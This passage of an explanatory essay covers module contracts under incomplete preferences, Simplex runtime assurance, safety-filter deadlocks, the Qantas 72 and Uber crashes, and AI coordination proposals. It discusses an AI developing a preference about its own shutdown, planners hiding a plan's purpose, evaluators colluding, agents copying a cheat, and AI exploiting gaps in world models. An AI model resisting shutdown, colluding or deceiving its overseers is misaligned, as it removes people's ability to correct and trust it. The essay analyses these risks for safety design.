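| Hillside | 2 | 1 |
| Marsh | 1 | 3 |
| Riverbank | 3 | 2 |

Both modules prefer the riverbank to the hillside, but they disagree about how the marsh compares with either. No single scale fits these preferences. If "no preference" meant equal scores, the marsh would score the same as both the hillside and the riverbank, so those two would also have equal scores.

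The animal will wake on the hillside with probability 1/4 and in the marsh with probability 3/4. One path leads from the hillside to the marsh and another from the marsh to the riverbank, and it has time to take only one. The feeding module would veto the first path and the drinking module would veto the second, so the animal would stay wherever it woke.

Before they know where the animal will wake, the modules can agree to give up their vetoes. If both do so completely, the drinking module loses on average, because the walk out of the marsh is three times as likely as the walk into it. The solution is to make its concession random. The feeding module gives up its veto for certain, and the drinking module gives up its own with probability 1/3:

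| Agreement | Hillside | Marsh | Riverbank | Feeding module's average | Drinking module's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Both give them up | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| Feeding gives up its veto, drinking does so with probability 1/3 | 0% | 75% | 25% | **1.50** | **2.75** |

In the last row, the animal is in the marsh as often as it was without a contract. The only change is that a quarter of the probability has moved from the hillside to the riverbank, which both modules like better. After the random draw, the agent's preferences also fit on a single scale. If the drinking module has given up its veto, the riverbank comes first, the marsh second and the hillside last. If it has kept its veto, the marsh and the riverbank can tie for first. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences of this kind will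 generally have a reason to complete them in this way.

This matters for the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for building an AI that lets people shut it down. An agent with complete preferences will nearly always prefer either an earlier or a later shutdown, which gives it a reason to cause or resist one. Thornley suggests training agents to have no preference between the two. If such agents tend to complete their preferences, they may develop a preference about when they are shut down and no longer be safe.

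### Objections to the contract

Wentworth and Lorell point out several weaknesses in their own model. Its modules ignore the future when they vote on a move but consider it when they make the contract. This makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences in advance. The value of each option can also change over time, so the contract may need to be a policy rather than a fixed ranking. And the modules may disagree about which opportunities will arise, so there may be no set of probabilities that suits them both. Bets might then help, as in Critch and Russell's cake example, but the weight on each module's goal would change as the bets were settled.

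*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, August 2023) challenges the main conclusion and presents theorems to show that an agent can keep incomplete preferences without following a strategy that is worse by its own standards. One way to do this is to plan ahead. Suppose the animal wakes on the hillside and has time for both walks. It can compare whole plans, and both modules prefer ending at the riverbank to staying on the hillside. The animal can therefore set off without any preference between the marsh and the other two places. One could reply that an agent that fixes its whole plan at the start has in effect completed its preferences then.

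Planning is harder for a committee of real modules than for a single agent that behaves like a committee. Suppose an animal plans to walk to a marsh to drink, then walk on to a place where it can eat. Once it reaches the marsh, the drinking module is better off staying there and would veto the second walk. If the feeding module could predict this, it would veto the first walk, so the plan works only if the modules' vote on it is binding.

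The contract also leaves open how to divide the gains. Wentworth and Lorell's method sets the drinking module's probability of giving up its veto at 1/3, but both modules gain at any probability between 1/6 and 2/3. Almost all the gain goes to the drinking module near 1/6 and to the feeding module near 2/3. A module could capture the agent before the agent's first move by exaggerating its losses to get better terms. The unified agent would then favour that module in every later decision.

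The modules also have to keep to the contract after the draw. If the animal wakes on the hillside, the feeding module has to let it walk from a place the module values at 2 to one it values at 1, and the module would do better by taking back its veto. In a program, a designer can prevent this by removing the veto from the code. Modules that can change the code, as Eurisko's could, would need an arbiter that they can't change to enforce the agreement.

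## What can a trusted coordinator guarantee about the whole agent?

A trusted coordinator can guarantee that an agent stays out of certain dangerous states, whatever its other parts propose, but only if several conditions hold. Engineers have worked out these conditions most fully for vehicles and aircraft, where a simple program supervises a more capable one that nobody can fully check.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

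The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes each command. A decision module predicts the result and, if it could be unsafe, hands control to a simple safety controller. Engineers have to verify the decision module and the safety controller, but not the complex controller.

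Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. A checker then reads the result once to confirm the order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The system therefore always produces a correctly sorted list, however the fast program works.

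An aircraft has no equivalent check, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is right. In Sha's solution, the decision module lets a command through unless the aircraft might be unable to recover after carrying it out. The Boeing 777 works on a similar principle. It has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's, and the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle.

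Engineers now call Simplex and related designs runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the untrusted controller was a person. A student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

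### What the guarantee depends on

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and as recoverable if the safety controller can keep the system within those limits forever from that point. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The decision module therefore has to switch to the safety controller while the state is still recoverable, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

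Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall d metres away at speed v, and its brakes slow it by a metres per second every second. It can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2 × a × d

If a is 1 and the wall is 8 metres away, the highest safe speed is 4 metres per second. A robot at that speed has to brake at once, and it stops just as it reaches the wall. The guarantee fails if the model is wrong or the switch is late:

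| Situation | Distance left when braking starts | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as planned | 8 m | 8 m | 0 |
| A wet floor halves the braking | 8 m | 16 m | 2.8 m/s |
| The switch comes half a second late | 6 m | 8 m | 2.0 m/s |

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. A designer can plan for the worst of a range of conditions. The robot would then always drive as if the floor were wet, at no more than 2.8 metres per second when it is 8 metres away.

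Safety checks also take time. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a decision module can use conditions engineers worked out in advance, which are quick to check but may be too cautious. It can also calculate what is safe while the system runs, which allows more freedom but may take too long on a small onboard computer. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no deadline for correcting the system's course.

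The safety controller also needs a safe state to reach. An aeroplane can't stop as a car can, so its safe state might be a circle it can fly repeatedly. Even the backup controller that plans the way there need not be trustworthy. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace advance verification of this controller with checks while the system runs. In designs of this kind, the system keeps the last escape plan that passed the check and follows it if the backup controller fails to find a new one. Mehmood and colleagues proved their version safe and used it to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, although the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

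Like a reference monitor, the trusted parts must control every path to the motors and be protected from the rest of the agent. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that its guarantee holds only if the decision module and safety controller run correctly. If all three share a processor, one crash could stop them all. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the trusted parts on separate hardware, so that malware in the complex controller can't reach them.

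People can also remove the protection themselves. The F-16's system has an off switch, and one pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably make pilots use it. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". They had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they let the system act only in the last second and a half before recovery became impossible. A larger safety margin might have protected fewer pilots if it had led more of them to switch the system off.

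### Several guarantees in one agent

Separate guarantees for each component do not automatically add up to a guarantee for the whole agent. Suppose a robot's wheels and arm each have a guard that limits their current to 6 amps, and the battery can supply 10. Both can stay within their limits while together drawing 12 amps and overloading the battery. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) makes the general point that giving each component its own Simplex design can't ensure the safety of the whole, because components interact. It proposes specifying what each component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return, then checking that these guarantees together imply the overall limit. For the robot, the arm's guard could guarantee a limit of 4 amps, which would keep the total within 10.

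Safety systems can also disagree, so they too need an arbiter. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. One experimental system deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, so it may avoid the ground by entering the forbidden airspace. A single system that considers every threat together might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to develop.

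### Safety and liveness

Lamport introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties in 1977 to reason about computer programs. A safety property holds if something bad never happens, such as a robot hitting a wall, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching its charger.

If a robot breaks a safety property, such as never driving into a wall, it does so at a definite moment, and an arbiter that predicts well enough can refuse the action that would cause it. A liveness property, such as eventually reaching the charger, has no such moment, because however long the robot has stood still, it might still get there. Adding a deadline, such as an hour, creates a definite moment of failure, but an arbiter still can't get the robot to the charger just by refusing actions. Refusing all movement would prevent the robot from driving into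 a wall, but it would also prevent it from reaching the charger.

Sha's sorting system guarantees that the job is done correctly and that it gets finished, because the slow program can do both. Most safety controllers can't finish the job. The F-16's system, for example, can pull the aircraft out of a dive but can't fly the mission. According to *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a common design leaves liveness to the ordinary controller and has a separate filter enforce safety. Even if the ordinary controller can reach every goal alone, it may not be able to with the filter, because the filter changes its commands.

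### A filter that stops the robot

Many robots use a filter that changes the controller's command as little as possible. The designer chooses a function h that is positive where the robot may go, zero at the edge of a forbidden area and negative inside it. Engineers call h a control barrier function. The filter picks the velocity closest to the controller's choice that satisfies

rate of change of h + α × h ≥ 0

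where α is a positive number. The robot may approach the forbidden area, but the speed at which h may fall shrinks to zero at the edge.

Suppose a robot, the centre of a round flower bed and the robot's goal lie on a straight line, in that order. The bed has a radius of 1.5 metres, and its centre is 3 metres from the goal. The robot's controller always steers straight for the goal, at a speed in metres per second equal to the remaining distance in metres. The filter slows the robot as it approaches the bed. At the edge, the controller's velocity points straight into the bed, so the filter cancels all of it and the robot stops 4.5 metres from the goal.

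Turning left or right would also be safe, but the filter stops the robot because stopping changes the controller's command less. This keeps the robot out of the flower bed, as the filter guarantees, but it also creates a deadlock, because the controller alone would have driven across the flowers and reached the goal.

A robot that is slightly to one side of the line escapes. Let θ be its angle from the stopping point, as seen from the centre of the bed. The filter removes only the part of the velocity that points into the bed, and the rest carries the robot along the edge, away from the stopping point, at a speed of

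3 × sin θ

The closer the robot is to the line, the longer it takes to get away. Each tenfold reduction in a small θ adds about 1.2 seconds. As with Lamport's donkey, for any deadline there are starting points from which the robot misses it, but they are rare.

A different controller can turn the stopping point into a trap. Suppose the controller corrects sideways errors six times as quickly as it closes the distance to the goal. It then tends to return the robot to the centre line before it has passed the bed. The speed along the edge, away from the stopping point, becomes

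(3 − 7.5 × cos θ) × sin θ

This is negative for any θ between 0 and about 66 degrees, so a robot on that part of the edge slides back to the stopping point and stays there, even if it is pushed a little to one side.

In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) found this kind of trap with a related controller that weighs progress and safety in one calculation. They used a round obstacle of the same size and the same six-to-one preference, and even a robot that started well away from the obstacle and to one side never reached its goal.

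### Where robots get stuck, and how to free them

An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in once it gets there. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that a filter like the one in the flower-bed example creates unwanted equilibria only on the edge of the forbidden area. For the simple robot above, they occur wherever on that edge the controller's command points straight into the area. Their positions do not depend on α, so making the filter brake earlier or later does not remove them.

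For movement in a plane, Mestres and colleagues also count these equilibria, provided that they are isolated points and the designer has tuned the filter suitably. If the forbidden area is bounded, as a flower bed is, their number is odd:

2l − 1, of which l are saddles

A saddle draws the system in from some directions and pushes it away in others, so almost no starting state ends there. Because l is at least 1, there is always at least one unwanted equilibrium. The controller that heads straight for the goal has one, a saddle at the stopping point. The controller that corrects sideways errors has three, the trap and a saddle 66 degrees to each side of it. Mestres and colleagues also describe an irregularly shaped obstacle that creates a trap for every controller that would otherwise reach the goal.

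Changing the controller can often remove the traps. Reis and colleagues add a third condition, which rotates the controller's preferred directions as the robot nears the edge so that its command never points straight into the obstacle. Every robot in their simulations then reached the goal. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the controller and the filter together, using simulated runs in which a robot is penalised for ending far from its goal. This removed traps in their tests while keeping the robot safe. But they note that when an obstacle leaves a hole in the safe area, the best one can expect is a single unstable equilibrium.

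The last equilibrium is hard to remove because of the shape of the space. According to *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026), no smooth rule for choosing a velocity from the current position can bring a robot to its goal from everywhere in a bounded area with obstacles. A non-smooth rule can do this, for example by always turning the robot left when it is exactly in line, or by adding random noise to its movements.

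Another remedy for deadlock is to add a navigation program that plans a route around obstacles before the robot gets near them. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) describes deadlock as a limitation of every safety filter that does not look ahead, and navigation as the usual solution. But reaching the goal then depends on the navigation program, and the filter's guarantee does not cover that program's mistakes.

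Several robots can also become obstacles to one another. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) counts robots as deadlocked when all of them have stopped, their filtered commands are zero, and none has cleared the area where they could collide. Every robot is safe in that state. AURA, the arbiter on the 5G network, left its two controllers at a similar standstill.

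### Qantas Flight 72

A safety system can also cause an accident if it acts on false information. On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down from 37,000 feet, injuring at least 110 of its 303 passengers. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the dive to false data from one of three units that measured the aircraft's speed, height and position in the air. The unit began to send brief bursts of wrong values, called spikes. Two minutes later the flight computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, by commanding the nose down.

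Lowering the nose is the right response when the angle of attack is dangerously high, because the wing may be about to lose lift. The computers compared three units, so one faulty unit should not have been enough to cause this response. They could ignore a single spike by using the last good value for the next 1.2 seconds, after which they went back to the current readings. A second spike at that moment got through. The ATSB found that the method was generally very effective but failed when spikes were 1.2 seconds apart.

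The fault had also escaped an earlier check because the unit did not detect its own false data. According to the ATSB report quoted in Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours in which the weakness led to such a command. Investigators never determined what set off the spikes. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) records that Airbus redesigned the method so that false data from any one unit could not affect it.

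The flight computers, which were the arbiter, made a mistake because their check on reports had a gap. By this report's tests, the faulty unit did not bypass them, since it sent its data by the route the designers intended, and it did not capture them, since the effect was rare rather than repeated. A perfect safety controller would not have prevented the dive, because the command was correct for the angle of attack the computers had accepted.

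### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with Uber's own driving system active, according to the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

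Volvo's factory-fitted system and Uber's software could each detect an imminent collision and brake the car. Uber resolved the conflict by switching Volvo's system off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports company officials as saying that Volvo's brakes were not compatible with the self-driving system. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* gives the more specific reason that Volvo's radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors.

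Uber had also disabled emergency braking in its own system, to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", and relied on the test driver to step in. But according to a preliminary NTSB report quoted in *NTSB Sheds New Light on Self-Driving Uber's Fatal Pedestrian Collision*, the system was not designed to alert the driver. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of test drivers in each car from two to one.

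The car first detected Herzberg about six seconds before the collision. Its software kept reclassifying her, and each time it treated her as a new object and lost the record of her movement, so it did not predict a collision. It determined that emergency braking was necessary only 1.3 seconds before impact. "Action suppression", a feature Uber's engineers had added to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, then delayed any response.

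A short delay can matter a great deal. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 miles an hour and can slow by 7 metres per second every second. If it brakes fully 1.3 seconds before it would hit someone, it stops just short of them. If it brakes a second later, it hits them at about 35 miles an hour. Real brakes take a moment to work, so the car might still hit the person even if it brakes at the earlier time, but much more slowly.

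The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures. In arbitration terms, Uber had prevented two systems from competing for the brakes by leaving neither able to make an emergency stop. The fallback was the operator, who could act in time only if she noticed the danger herself. A Simplex design would have needed an emergency brake that worked without the operator and could overrule the driving software.

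Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. The designers of the F-16's system had the same worry, so they made it act only at the last moment when it could still save the aircraft, whereas Uber's delay continued past the point when the car could still avoid a crash.

### Trusted coordinators for advanced AI

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe also depend on a trusted coordinator with authority over less trusted parts. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then an Oxford researcher, argued that people should think of highly capable AI as a collection of services rather than a single mind with goals of its own. In *The Open Agency Model*, he later applied this idea to difficult and consequential tasks. Some AI systems would propose plans, others would evaluate them, and people would choose a plan for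 further systems to carry out. He calls this arrangement an "open agency", in contrast to an opaque agent that does everything itself.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes something closer to Simplex. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which comes from three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines what counts as safe, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For the robot driving towards a wall, the world model is the braking equation, the specification is "do not hit the wall", and the verifier checks that v² is no more than 2 × a × d.

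The two proposals need different things to be true:

| Assumption | Open agency | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | No plan takes effect before people approve it, and the systems that carry it out do only what it allows | The AI affects the world only in ways the world model includes |
| Honest reports | Planners can't hide a plan's purpose, and evaluators don't collude with them | Sensors give the verifier accurate information about the current situation |
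| Competence | Evaluators and people can recognise a harmful plan | The world model covers every relevant effect, and the specification covers every relevant harm |
| Relative capability | Planners can't find harmful plans that look good to every evaluator | The AI can't find and exploit differences between the world model and the world |

Drexler's *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks*, a follow-up to the open agency proposal, addresses the problem of getting honest reports. It points out that a plan has to specify concrete actions, which makes it at least partly interpretable. Evaluators can also favour plans with clear explanations that stand up to scrutiny. This helps when the harm is visible in the steps, but less when each step looks harmless, as when the cleaning robot's arm pushed a bin into a doorway. Coordinators of language-model teams may also prefer a well-written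 report to a sound one, so evaluators would need to test explanations rather than just read them.

In a 2022 essay, Drexler also argued that designers can avoid collusion by using systems with different training and information, limiting how they communicate, and rewarding them for pointing out each other's mistakes. One system that refuses to collude could then expose the others' collusion. That argument is weaker if all the systems are copies of one model, or if they learn from each other, as the agents that copied an accepted cheat did.

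Critics object that dividing an AI into services does not remove the hard part of making it safe. Narrow services may be too weak for the tasks that matter, but if the services are strong enough, one of them, probably the planner, may be a general intelligence that is as hard to make safe as a single agent. In a follow-up, Drexler responds to the first concern by arguing that language models in different roles can together form strong problem-solving systems. In response to the second, Drexler argues that an open agency is relatively tolerant of faults, so people can use imperfect methods to make each part safe. This argument depends on evaluators keeping up with planners, which is the problem of relative scale that Demski and Garrabrant raised.

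Guaranteed safe AI is less exposed to this problem in one respect, because a verifier can check a proof even if the system that wrote it is far more capable. Hobbs and colleagues similarly claim that, with runtime assurance, verifying safety does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complex. But the guarantee covers only what is in the world model. A more capable AI can find more ways to affect the world, some of which may be missing from the model.

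*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a guarantee does not require a model of the whole world, because the detail required depends on the specification and on how people use the system. Where possible, the model should also overestimate the range of things that could happen. This argument is good for a robot that must stay out of a flower bed, but weaker for an AI that advises millions of people, because a specification such as "cause no serious harm" would require a model of how they respond. A model cautious enough to include everything they might do could rule out almost any advice.

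In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews work on systems that plan with world models and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not establish safety. Errors can also enter through observations, as on Qantas Flight 72, or through memory, evaluation, plan execution or later updates. A guaranteed safe AI would therefore need a defence against false observations as well as a proof about its actions.

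### How small failure rates add up

When a guarantee is not absolute, its value depends on how often each of its conditions fails. Suppose a coordinator supervises 100 independent tasks and makes a harmful mistake of its own on 0.5 per cent of them. The probability of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Now suppose that it also accepts a harmful false report on 1 per cent of tasks, and that some part of the agent bypasses it on 0.1 per cent. If no task fails in more than one way, the total failure rate is 1.6 per cent per task, and the probability of at least one failure is

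1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

These rates are invented, but they show how little a better coordinator might help by itself:

| Change | Failure rate per task | Chance of at least one failure in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 80% |
| No bypass | 1.5% | 78% |
| Half as many mistakes by the coordinator | 1.35% | 74% |
| No mistakes by the coordinator | 1.1% | 67% |
| No accepted false reports | 0.6% | 45% |

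Someone who tested only the coordinator's own decisions would measure the 0.5 per cent failure rate and miss more than two thirds of the failures. Keeping the chance of any failure in 100 tasks below 10 per cent would require a total failure rate of about 0.1 per cent per task. Bypass alone would cause failures at nearly that rate.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't. If a coordinator accepts a false report because of a gap in its checks, it may accept the same report on every similar task. In the extreme case, either all 100 tasks fail or none do. The chance of any failure is then only 1.6 per cent, but the average is still 1.6 failures per hundred tasks. That would be better for an agent if even one mistake would be disastrous, but worse if it could recover from a few mistakes but not from a hundred.
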